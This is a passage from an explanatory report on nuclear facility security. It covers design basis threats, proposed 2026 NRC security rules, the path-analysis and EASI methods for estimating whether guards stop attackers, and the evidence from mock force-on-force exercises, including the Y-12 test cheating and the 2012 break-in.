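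Each increase required more guards, weapons and barriers, and sites took years to comply. The expense gave the department a reason to keep dangerous material in fewer places, and by 2012 it had removed the material that needed the most protection from its Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. A government that pays for its own guards has the same reason as a private company to prefer a weaker assumed attacker.

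Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, object that the NRC, the DOE and the Department of Defense each assume a different attacker. Sites that hold equivalent nuclear material can therefore have different levels of security, depending on which agency is in charge, and a thief who wants highly enriched uranium could choose the weaker site. The paper recommends a single DBT for every site where an attack could be catastrophic, including power reactors. If a private company lacks the money or legal powers to meet that standard, Kirkham and Kuperman say the government should supply the missing security. They argue that the present system instead artificially reduces the assumed threat to fit what the company can do.

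The argument for a single DBT is hard to answer where two sites hold the same material. If a company and a government laboratory each store enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, a theft from either would do the same harm, and only their budgets differ. The argument is weaker for power reactors. Kirkham and Kuperman acknowledge that sabotage would do its damage around the plant, whereas terrorists could set off a stolen or home-made bomb anywhere. They cite an estimate that even a bomb that largely failed would kill 10,000 people in a financial district. Under the graded approach, that difference would justify a stronger defence for the uranium than for the reactor. They reply that the government lacks reliable information about the likely consequences at different sites, or about which sites attackers would prefer, and so cannot justify treating them differently. But the same ignorance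 would make it hard to decide how strong the single DBT should be.

Defenders of the present system can also point to cost. The paper argues for bringing the risk of a successful attack as close to zero as available resources allow, but somebody has to decide how much is available. Public money spent on guarding reactors cannot also pay for tracking terrorist groups, which might prevent attacks on many kinds of target. The paper also concedes that the alternatives to a DBT, including game theory, might not allocate resources any better. Its most useful proposal is to separate the description of the attacker from the decision about who pays. Officials could then base the assumed attacker on the evidence and say openly which part of the defence the public will provide. The 2003 standard hides that division because it defines the threat by what a private guard force can be expected to stop.

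### An army at the gate

Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022. The plant has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. The attackers used armoured vehicles, and the fighting set a training building on fire. The American rule of 1967 excludes this kind of attack. Ukraine's government was responsible for stopping the Russian attack, but its army was fighting on several fronts and could not protect the plant.

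The danger also continued after the capture. Ukrainian staff had to run the plant under the orders of an occupying force. Fighting repeatedly cut the power lines that supply the cooling pumps, and the plant fell back on diesel generators. A DBT describes people who break in, do their damage and leave or die, not attackers who stay for years and control the staff.

The Zaporizhzhia plant relied largely on equipment that engineers had installed in case of accidents. Diesel generators work the same way whether a storm or a shell has cut the power line. The operators had also shut down all six reactors by September 2022. Fuel gives off less heat the longer it has been out of use, which leaves more time to restore cooling after a failure. The NRC reasoned similarly about aircraft when it required plants to cope with fires and explosions, whatever their cause. A state can fail to stop the attackers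 it is responsible for stopping, and the plant's safety then depends on how much damage it can withstand.

### The proposed American rules of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and to make its reactor security rules responsive to "credible risks" and less burdensome. The NRC published the resulting proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), on 26 June, with comments due by 27 July. Its explanation describes no change to the DBT, and power reactors would still have to protect against the attackers described in the existing regulation.

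The proposal would change what plants must do about those attackers, and some sites would no longer have to consider them:

| Subject | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders at a power reactor | At least ten | The plant decides how many it needs |
| Who responds | The plant's own armed force | Police or other outside forces could do part or all of the job |
| Plant's tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
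| Each shift member's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Some separate stores of spent fuel | Must protect against the DBT | Could choose rules that do not require it |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the new standard of protection as a change in wording, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that "high" and "reasonable" assurance meant the same thing in practice. The fuel stores affected hold spent fuel in heavy casks, away from any working reactor. An attack on them would have much smaller consequences than an attack on a reactor, so the graded approach supports less strict rules for them. A new reactor could also be exempt from most physical security rules if its owner showed that the assumed attackers could not cause a serious release of radiation even with nobody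 there to stop them. This would reward designers for building security in from the start.

Dropping the minimum of ten responders is harder to judge. Keeping ten people on duty at all hours takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and training. Critics once called ten too few, and the industry answered that the average site employed about 75 security staff across all shifts. A fixed number also fits poorly with performance-based regulation. Without the minimum, however, safety would depend more on each plant's own calculations, and the proposal would also halve the drills that help test them. Plants would still hold one full mock attack a year, and the 2005 law separately requires the NRC to conduct such exercises at each power plant at least every three years.

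Letting the police respond would also shift some of the fighting from the company's guards to public employees, though the assumed attackers would stay the same. Kirkham and Kuperman also wanted the government to provide security at private plants, but as an addition for sites that could not meet a higher standard. Under this proposal, government security could replace guards the company already pays for. A plant that wanted to rely entirely on outside forces would need the Commission's approval. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry and itself between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

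The NRC justifies the lighter training schedule by the record of existing plants, whose guards have years of experience. Companies that build new reactors have no such record, and the NRC asks the public in its proposal whether they should get the same relief. The NRC's other rewrites under the order also leave the DBT unchanged. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (NRC, 2026) deals with radioactive sources. The parts of the regulations listed in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, which covers a large licensing proposal from July 2026, do not include the part that contains the DBT.

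The security rule was apparently still a proposal in late November 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that in October the NRC finished a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. If the Commission adopts the security rule as proposed, the rule will take effect 30 days after publication, and plants will have 180 days from publication to comply. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements.

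Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the commissioners decide. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear power and supports much of the programme, urges the NRC in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how each commissioner votes. Reviews by the NRC's standing committee of outside reactor experts will not make these decisions easier to follow. In a rule of 17 November 2026, the NRC described threat assessment, physical security and mock attacks as outside those reviews, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

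## How do engineers calculate whether a site would stop the assumed attacker?

Once officials have described the attacker, the site's operator has to show that its defences would stop that attacker. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, adapted the usual method from systems engineering in the 1970s. The standard textbook is Mary Lynn Garcia's *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, and *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) summarises the method for designers of new reactors. Engineers define what they are protecting and from whom, design the defences, calculate how well they would work, and redesign them until they are good enough.

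### Choosing what to protect

Engineers first identify the targets, because nobody can protect everything on a site. At Arvenia's research reactor, where officials worry about theft, the target is the store of uranium fuel. Sabotage at a power station is more complicated because reactors have spare equipment, so wrecking one cooling pump achieves little if a second takes over. Engineers therefore look for target sets, which are combinations of equipment or operator actions whose combined loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core. They start from the fault trees that safety engineers draw to show which combinations of failures cause an accident.

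Suppose a reactor has two target sets. A saboteur must destroy both pumps to complete the first and both power supplies to complete the second. If guards protect one pump and one power supply, the saboteur cannot complete either set, so the operator can concentrate walls and guards in a few rooms instead of defending all four items. But a target set that the engineers missed may get no protection.

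### Finding the weakest path

Engineers next draw an adversary sequence diagram, which shows every path to the target. They divide the site into areas, one inside another, such as the grounds, the building and the vault, with a layer of protection around each. For every layer they list the ways through, such as a gate, a door, a wall or an air duct. They merge any that have identical security, then give each entry on the list a probability of detection and a delay time. If only one wall separates an outer area from the vault, they must draw that shortcut too, or the calculation will include layers that attackers can avoid.

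A path takes one way through each layer. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter and Rodriguez, 2007), a set of notes for a Sandia training course, uses a sample site whose six layers have two, three, three, two, two and one ways through. Multiplying these gives 72 paths to the target. A thief also has to get out, perhaps by a different path, so a theft has 72 × 72 = 5,184 possible paths. At each layer, the attackers might use force, stealth or deceit, such as a false pass. Software works through the combinations and ranks the paths, and analysts judge the site by the weakest one.

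Path analysis needs a fixed site with a countable number of ways in. According to slides from the U.S. Department of Energy, specialists in an IAEA research project ran tabletop exercises, in which experts talk through an attack over a map or model, for three case studies of a power plant, an irradiator and a shipment of radioactive material. They used path analysis only for the plant and the irradiator. A lorry offers few paths to compare, and a person who misuses an AI model has no site to cross.

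### The critical detection point

The critical detection point is the last point on a path at which detection still leaves the guards enough time to respond. At Arvenia's reactor, the guards need six minutes to reach the fuel store. The operator wants to stop the attackers before they remove any fuel, so only the way in matters. The weakest path has three layers, with these invented figures:

| Layer | Chance of detection | Time the attackers still need | Can the guards arrive in time? |
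|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 0.8 | 8 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 0.9 | 3 minutes | No |

The building door is the critical detection point. The chance that the attackers pass both the fence and the building door unnoticed is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption, P_I, is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The vault door has the best sensor on the site, and with it the operator would detect 99% of attacks. But in nine attacks out of 100, the first alarm would come at the vault door, which is too late.

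Detection requires a working sensor and a person who looks at the alarm and judges that it is real. Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability of detection in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, a report for the US regulator. They multiply the probabilities that the sensor detects the intruder, that its signal reaches the alarm station, and that the person there assesses it correctly. If each is 0.95, the probability of detection is about 0.86.

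Analysts also assume that the attackers will make the best use of the path. The attackers try to avoid being noticed until the critical detection point, even if that slows them down, and then hurry because an alarm can no longer bring the guards in time. This is a cautious assumption, since real attackers may not know how long the guards take to arrive.

### Allowing for uncertain times

The Arvenian calculation treats every time as exact, but guards may be slow one night and a door may hold longer than expected. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, published a formula that allows for this and runs on a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For a path with three sensors, the formula is:

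P_I = P(A₁) × P(R|A₁)
+ [1 − P(A₁)] × P(A₂) × P(R|A₂)
+ [1 − P(A₁)] × [1 − P(A₂)] × P(A₃) × P(R|A₃)

- P(A₁) is the chance that the first sensor leads to an alarm that reaches the guards. It equals the probability of detection multiplied by P(C), the probability that the message gets through.
- P(R|A₁) is the chance that the guards, once they have that alarm, arrive before the attackers finish.
- The second and third lines cover attacks in which the earlier sensors raised no alarm.

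Bennett and Sasser calculated P(R|A) by assuming that the attackers' and guards' times are independent and normally distributed. P(R|A) is then approximately 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7M/S)), where M is the average time the attackers still need minus the average time the guards need, and S is the standard deviation of the difference between the two times. If the two averages are equal, M is zero and the guards have an even chance of arriving in time.

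In their illustration, a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground in view of a camera, and breaks through an outer and an inner door to reach a vital component. The camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting the saboteur, and each door sensor has a 0.97 chance. An alarm reaches the guards with probability 0.9, and they take four minutes on average to arrive. A camera alarm gives them 7.6 minutes, which is ample. But the outer door's sensor triggers only once the saboteur is through the door, which leaves 3.6 minutes and a 13% chance that the guards arrive in time. The inner door's sensor leaves six seconds. The probability that the guards interrupt the attack in time, P_I, is only 0.35, even though two of the three sensors almost always detect the saboteur.

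Bennett and Sasser then changed one input at a time. Raising the camera's chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.8 increased P_I to 0.75, and halving the guards' response time increased it to 0.91. A potentially cheaper solution is to have the outer door's sensor sound three minutes earlier, when the saboteur starts to attack the door. By the same formula, P_I would again be 0.91, with the same camera and guards.

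### System effectiveness and conditional risk

EASI covers only whether the guards arrive in time. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that they then stop the attackers, by killing or capturing them or making them flee. System effectiveness, P_E, is the chance that both things happen:

P_E = P_I × P_N

If Arvenia's guards have a 0.8 chance of winning the fight, P_E is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. Analysts can combine this with the harm that a successful attack would do. If C is the severity of the consequences, conditional risk is:

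R = (1 − P_E) × C

Arvenia's officials give the theft of the uranium the highest value on their scale, 1, so the conditional risk is 0.28. The risk is conditional because the formula assumes that an attack occurs. *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, makes the same assumption by giving the design basis threat (DBT) a probability of 1. The 0.28 is therefore not Arvenia's chance of losing its fuel this year, because that also depends on how often anyone attacks, which is much harder to estimate.

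Arvenia's DBT gives the armed attackers only a passive insider, who can pass on information but does not touch the alarms. If the DBT instead assumed an active insider who disabled the sensor on the building door, P_I would fall to 0.50, and the P_E the operator reports would fall from 0.72 to 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The operator would still detect 95% of attacks, but almost half of those too late.

The redesign step lets the operator compare improvements before paying for them. Suppose the operator can afford either better fence sensors, which would raise the chance of detection at the fence from 0.5 to 0.7, or a thicker vault door, which would take the attackers four minutes longer to break. With the thicker door, an alarm at the vault would leave the guards seven minutes, which is enough time to arrive.

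| Design | P_E with every sensor working | P_E if an insider disables the building door's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Present design | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Better fence sensors | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Thicker vault door | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The thicker door is better in both cases, and it greatly reduces the damage that the insider can do. It moves the critical detection point inwards, so the vault's sensor now detects attackers early enough for responders to stop them. But if attackers can break through the wall beside the door in three minutes, they will do that instead, and the new door will add nothing. Whitehead and colleagues call the remedy balanced protection, which means that an attacker should meet equally effective defences on every path. They accept that perfect balance is neither possible nor desirable, since some walls have to be thick for structural reasons.

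### Simulating the fight

Engineers need a way to estimate figures like the 0.8 for Arvenia's guards. At first, the US Department of Energy used a quick mathematical model of a battle. Its ASSESS program, released in 1989, found the ten paths with the lowest P_I and used the model to estimate P_N for each. Such simple models mainly use the number of people, their weapons and their arrival times. In an invented example, three guards face two attackers, and each casualty is equally likely to be on either side. The guards win if they stop both attackers before losing all three guards, which happens in 11 cases out of 16, so P_N is 0.69. This calculation doesn't account for whether the guards are behind a wall or crossing open ground.

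After several years, the department and most of its sites concluded that the battle model in ASSESS was too simple. From about 1992 they used military simulations, in which people at computers controlled the individual attackers and guards. According to Byrum and colleagues, the simulations ran no faster than real time. That became impractical when the department strengthened its DBT after September 2001.

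Newer programs control both sides automatically. They use tables of hit and kill probabilities to decide the result of every shot, and analysts repeat the attack hundreds of times. If the guards win 360 of 500 runs, the estimate of P_E is 0.72, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. With 50,000 runs, the margin would be less than half a point. But the margin reflects only random variation between runs. If the analysts have entered the wrong delay for the vault door, more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

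Simulating the whole attack also avoids a problem with multiplying P_I by P_N. The two numbers must describe the same attack, and the path with the lowest P_I may not be the most dangerous. Suppose the guards interrupt 95% of attacks on a second path into Arvenia's reactor but must cross open ground to do so, and win only 60% of the fights there. P_E on that path is 0.57, lower than the 0.72 on the path with the lowest P_I. An analyst who ranked the paths by P_I alone might never examine it. In 2007 Matter and Rodriguez described combining a path's P_I with a crude estimate of P_N as "now-discredited", although they still taught it because full simulations were impractical on a course. The definition of P_E still holds, but analysts now usually add detail to a path, such as what each attacker carries and does at each moment, and simulate that scenario.

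British sites have been slower to adopt the software. The UK's National Nuclear Laboratory asked ONR to consider it, arguing that statistical results would remove some of the subjectivity and bias of expert opinion. ONR's expert panel supported the software as an optional aid but doubted that low-hazard sites could justify the cost. A simulation applies the same rules to every attack, which a group of experts may not do, but experts can still bias the results because they choose the program, scenarios and performance data, and interpret the output.

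### Where the assumptions fail

Arvenia's P_I of 0.90 is correct only if the fence and door sensors fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails one night in ten, P_I falls to 0.81 and P_E to 0.65. Attackers who could cause the failure, or knew when it would happen, would set off no alarm in time.

The EASI formula has the same weakness in how it treats messages. In Bennett and Sasser's illustration, messages get through with probability 0.9. If a radio that fails stays broken for the rest of the attack, the guards can hear about at most 90% of attacks. Yet with the faster guards, the formula gives a P_I of 0.907, because it treats each alarm as an independent chance to reach the guards, even if the radio has already failed. The error is small here, but it grows as an operator adds sensors that depend on the same radio.

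A cyber attack can make many sensors fail at once. If all of Arvenia's alarms travel over one computer network and attackers disable it, P_I is zero however good the sensors are. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) examines two ways of including computer systems in the calculation of P_E. But international guidance still largely separates the evaluation of physical and computer security. The IAEA's draft *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022) covers some aspects of blended attacks but leaves evaluating computer security to other publications.

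Deceit also changes the calculation. An attacker with a convincing pass walks through the gate and the building door without setting off an alarm or breaking anything, which removes most of the delay. Analysts can model this by replacing the sensor's chance of detection with the chance that a guard spots the false pass. That chance depends on how alert the guard is, and it is harder to measure than how long a door withstands a drill.

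Insiders are the hardest case. An insider may start at any point on the path, perhaps already past the critical detection point. When an insider helps outside attackers, analysts can lower the detection, delay and response figures, as with the disabled sensor in Arvenia. But the smuggling ring in Arvenia's DBT steals small amounts over months, so there is no single race between attackers and guards, and the 0.72 does not apply. Detection depends much more on records of how much material should be in the store. Matter and Rodriguez used worksheets rather than path software to analyse insiders who act alone.

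Even when the method fits the attack, the result depends on the detection and delay figures. The IAEA's draft lists tests, models and expert judgement as sources for these figures. Models replace tests that would be too dangerous or expensive, and experts supply numbers when data are scarce. Byrum and colleagues advise operators to treat a manufacturer's figures only as a starting point and to test equipment in all the conditions in which it has to work. Even if a sensor detects all 30 test intruders, its true chance of detection could still be as low as about 0.90, at the usual 95% confidence level. The tests also cover only the attack methods that the testers thought of.

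### Which inputs matter most

Analysts can vary many inputs at once and use regression to find which explain most of the variation in P_E. In one example from Byrum and colleagues, using figures for a notional facility, the guards' chance of hitting and killing an attacker explained 51% of the variation. Adding the chance of detection at the perimeter brought the total to 73%. Four more inputs, including the time needed to break into the reactor building, raised it only to 82%.

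In a second example, the most important input depended on the statistical method. With the raw numbers, the guards' shooting was again the most important, but six inputs together explained only half of the variation. The analysts then replaced each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, which works better when one quantity steadily rises or falls with another, but not in a straight line. With ranks, seven inputs explained 87% of the variation, and the mass of the attackers' explosives was the most important.

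The facility in these examples is notional, so they are not evidence about real plants. But officials typically set the mass of explosives in the DBT, and engineers cannot determine it by measuring the site. If P_E is as sensitive to explosives at a real site as in the second example, a policy change like the extra ten kilograms in Arvenia's DBT could affect the result more than a new set of sensors would.

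A single value of P_E also doesn't show how sure the analysts are. In another notional example from Byrum and colleagues, the true P_E has a 50% probability of being at least 0.89 and a 95% probability of being at least 0.75. An operator could honestly report either number. If a regulator required a P_E of 0.80, it would also have to specify a confidence level, because the site would pass on the first number and fail on the second.

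Analysts can use the same statistics to decide where to put guards, by removing each post from the model and measuring the effect on P_E. These results would matter more under the 2026 American proposal to let each power plant decide how many armed responders it needs. A company that wanted fewer guards would have a financial reason to choose favourable inputs, such as a high chance of hitting an attacker. Inspectors would need to check those inputs as well as the final P_E, partly through live exercises, because it is hard to model guards who are tired or badly trained.

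## What do mock attacks show that calculations cannot?

To calculate P_E, engineers need a figure for everything the guards do, including how fast they move and how often they hit an attacker. A force-on-force exercise replaces many of those figures with real guards, who defend their own site against a trained team playing the attackers in the DBT. It can also expose mistakes that nobody thought to model. After watching such exercises, American inspectors have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets so that they don't shoot each other. The drawback is that a plant stages only one or two attacks in a visit, whereas a simulation can repeat an attack thousands of times.

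### How an exercise works

The NRC has run mock attacks at power plants since 1991 and now inspects each plant every three years. An inspection takes two separate weeks on site, according to a 2026 NRC paper on the programme.

In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study its written defence plan and talk through possible attacks. They choose a target set for the attackers to destroy and design an attack on it with advice from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. They look for weak points in the defence instead of choosing an attack at random.

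The mock adversary force, the team that plays the attackers, then turns the inspectors' outline into a detailed plan and rehearses it. Some of the plant's staff see this plan before the exercise because they must prepare instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. The plant can object that the attack is unrealistic, goes beyond the DBT or lacks detail.

The mock attack takes place in the second week. Both sides fire blanks, and lasers on their weapons trigger sensors that record hits. The attackers try to reach the target set and simulate destroying it. A separate group of guards stays out of the exercise and continues to protect the plant.

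Inspectors have sorted the results into four categories. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, in 17 inspections at power plants and one at a fuel facility:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
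| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed all of the target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much for inspectors to judge it | 0 |

Guards can beat the attackers and still receive an "indeterminate" result if they use tactics that the plant's plan does not include or that conflict with their training, because a lucky improvisation is little evidence of whether the plan works.

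If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant promptly takes compensatory measures where needed, such as posting extra guards at the weak point. It then works out a permanent correction, which inspectors check later. Inspectors may have to repeat an exercise if a problem such as a controller's mistake prevented them from judging it.

Every ineffective exercise between 2018 and 2025 led to a "green" finding, the lowest of four grades, meaning very low security significance. That is surprisingly mild for losing a whole target set. The NRC takes no further action on a green finding once the plant has corrected the problem.

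### Results since the 1990s

By 1998, the NRC's first programme of mock attacks, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations, had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them (47%), the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough destruction to cause a meltdown (Lyman 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*).

Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security, but other accounts agree with his figure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) reported serious lapses at nearly half of the country's reactors. David Orrik, who led the tests, told Congress in 2002 that his team had found a significant weakness in 46% of them, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. By "significant" he meant that the attackers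 had simulated sabotaging a target set. The guards also faced a weaker attacker than today's, because the NRC did not strengthen the DBT until 2003. According to POGO, the old DBT assumed three outside attackers.

The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998. The Los Angeles Times described the decision as part of a cost-cutting reorganisation, while Lyman blames pressure from an industry embarrassed by the results. Orrik filed a formal dissent, and he and his supporters took their concerns to the press. On 10 November the NRC's chairman reinstated the tests, with 11 sites still to be visited (NRC, 1998).

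Mock attackers now win much less often than in the 1990s. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The two in 2025 were 6% of that year's exercises. If they took place at different sites, guards lost at 11% of the sites inspected, which is the fairer figure to compare with 47% in the 1990s. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10% of plants fail each year and accepts that security has improved significantly. The improvement is probably real, since guards lose less often even though the mock attackers are stronger. But the NRC has also changed how it runs the tests, so nobody can say exactly how much of the difference comes from better security.

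### How a test can mislead

Guards know roughly when a mock attack will come. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* puts the notice at about six weeks. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that the plant needs this notice to arrange two sets of guards and to make sure everyone involved knows the attack isn't real. But six weeks also gives a plant time to repair cameras and rehearse.

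In the 1990s plants could also use more guards in the tests than their security plans promised. The NRC stopped this when it restarted the tests in 1999. In the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999), an official explained the new rule with a hypothetical plant that had promised five immediate responders and five in reserve. Only those ten could take part. When the exercise began, the reserves would be asked by radio where they were and would have to respond from there, even if they were in the cafeteria.

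GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) found similar problems in the reports of 80 exercises held before the attacks of September 2001. Plants used stronger defences than on a normal day. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, some participants carried rubber guns, and the exercises did not test the full DBT. The NRC replied that the issues GAO raised were relatively minor. But most of these conditions helped the guards, so the 47% failure rate probably understated how weak the plants were.

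A plan that several people have seen can also leak. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* quotes an example from a later test that GAO auditors were watching. During a safety walk-through, a site employee made motions that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening.

Safety rules and simulations also distort mock attacks, though not always in the guards' favor. A pause for safety may give either side time to think. According to NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), exercises are especially unrealistic when attackers use narrow openings through a security boundary, and the two sides may not get a fair chance to engage each other. The NRC's staff therefore plan to stop staging such tactics and to assess them in other inspections. This would avoid some unfair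 results, but the NRC would lose the evidence that only live tests of those tactics can give.

### Who plays the attackers

Before 2001, a plant's mock attackers often included its own guards, guards from other companies and police officers. The NRC later required a trained team that met set standards. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the team. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. This conflict of interest could have made tests too easy at those plants, because a win by the attackers would have embarrassed Wackenhut's own guards and might have lost the company a contract. It could also have made tests too hard at plants guarded by a rival, where Wackenhut had a reason to win.

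The industry still manages the mock attackers. The NEI has one team, and two power companies, Entergy and NextEra, share the other. The NRC relies on three safeguards to keep the exercises it runs fair: its inspectors and military advisers oversee the mock attackers, the laser equipment meets a government standard, and the NRC designs the attack plans itself.

The best-documented case of a compromised test comes from the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Department of Energy stores highly enriched uranium. Wackenhut guarded this site too. In June 2003 its guards won all four mock attacks in a test, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose some. The site's federal manager asked for an investigation. In January 2004 the department's inspector general reported that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations shortly before the test, and concluded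 that the results were unreliable.

Guards also told the inspector general about practices that went back to the 1980s. They said they had learned in advance which building the attackers would target, and that managers had replaced weaker guards with better ones on the day of the exercise. Some guards had covered their laser sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline to keep them from recording hits. Officials might have accepted the 2003 result as proof of excellent security if they had not had a calculation to compare it with.

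### The 2012 break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They reached the outer wall of the building that holds the uranium, painted slogans on it and struck it with a hammer. They had set off alarms on the way, but false alarms were common, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed maintenance workers were making the noise. The inspector general's report on the break-in criticised the first officer on the scene for failing to take control of the intruders.

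The heavily armed guards at Y-12 had trained to fight a far more dangerous enemy. Their training made no difference, because they did not realise that intruders had entered the site. The sensors worked, but the guards had learned to distrust them. A scheduled exercise is unlikely to reveal this problem, because everybody expects an attack on the night of a test and takes alarms seriously.

The break-in shows that the site could fail to recognise slow intruders on an ordinary night. It doesn't show that terrorists could have stolen the uranium, because the activists did not get into the building and armed guards might have reacted differently to gunfire or an explosion. While examining security at Y-12 after the break-in, a federal inspector also found a copy of the guards' knowledge test, with the answers, in a patrol vehicle.

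### Covert tests at airports

Security staff cannot prepare for a test they don't know about. Government testers regularly try to carry fake bombs and weapons past airport screeners without warning. These tests are much safer than an unannounced mock attack on a nuclear plant, where guards might shoot the testers.

Before September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration had a small red team that carried out mock attacks. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time, and that his managers had failed to act on the results. He was not a neutral witness, because he had filed a whistleblower complaint, but the federal investigation of that complaint also found that the agency had grossly mismanaged the programme. The team's results were a clear warning, but they did little good because nobody had to correct the problems.

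In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. If the attempts were independent, the testers' true success rate was probably between 88% and 99%. The rate for real terrorists could differ, because the testers knew the screening procedures unusually well. Seventy attempts still provide much stronger evidence than two mock attacks can give about a power plant.

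### What a pass and a failure prove

When guards lose a mock attack, the organisers have found a plan that worked against that site's defences. The operator can study what happened and close the gap without knowing how often the plan would succeed. A win shows only that the guards beat one plan on one occasion, and attackers might still succeed by another route or at another time.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Arvenia's reactor has a P_E of 0.72, so its guards should win 72% of fair exercises. A better-defended site has a P_E of 0.95. An inspector who does not know which of the two sites she is visiting, and thinks either equally likely, stages two independent exercises:

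| Result | Chance at the stronger site | Chance at the weaker site | What the inspector should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards win both | 0.90 | 0.52 | 64% likely to be the stronger site |
| Guards lose at least one | 0.10 | 0.48 | 83% likely to be the weaker site |

Two wins barely help her because the weaker site also wins both exercises about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that P_E is at least 0.95, the guards would have to win 59 exercises in a row, which would take about 90 years at two exercises every three years.

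A single loss isn't conclusive either, since the stronger site loses at least one of its two exercises about one time in ten. If every American site had a P_E of 0.95, we would expect one or two losses in the 33 exercises of 2025, and there were two. But the yearly total could be the same if most sites were nearly perfect and a few were bad.

These calculations assume a fair test. If the conditions favour the guards, a loss is stronger evidence of poor security. The 27 plants that failed in the 1990s had advance notice and often had extra guards, so their failures are hard to dismiss. A win under such conditions is weaker evidence of good security, and it is almost no evidence if the guards have seen the plan, as at Y-12 in 2003. If the conditions favour the attackers, as when a simulation lets them through an opening too easily, a loss is weaker evidence of poor security.

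A win also provides no evidence about what the exercise left out. Of the 61 problems that the NRC's security inspectors found at power plants in 2025, 41 concerned computer security and only five came from the inspections that include mock attacks.

### The dispute over fewer exercises

The NRC cut the number of mock attacks it stages per inspection from three to two in 2014, and to one in January 2026, when it also began to pay closer attention to an exercise that the plant runs itself. In February 2026 its staff proposed going back to two, because a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack. The commissioners rejected the proposal in April. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028, the NRC should only observe a single exercise run by the plant (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

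The NEI had asked for this in July 2025. The industry argues that plants have improved over two decades and that the present system is expensive and adversarial. The staff's plan for two exercises would already have cut the time inspectors spend on each mock-attack inspection from 393 hours to between 144 and 208. Companies also know their own buildings, and Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that their help would make the attacks more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target.

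The commissioners also agreed to drop labels such as "effective" and "ineffective", and a lost exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself. The staff believe the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over the attack plans. The strongest part of the case for change is that a company that faces no penalty for losing has less reason to ask for an easy test or hide its mistakes. The cheating at Y-12 shows that people may cheat when they badly want to win.

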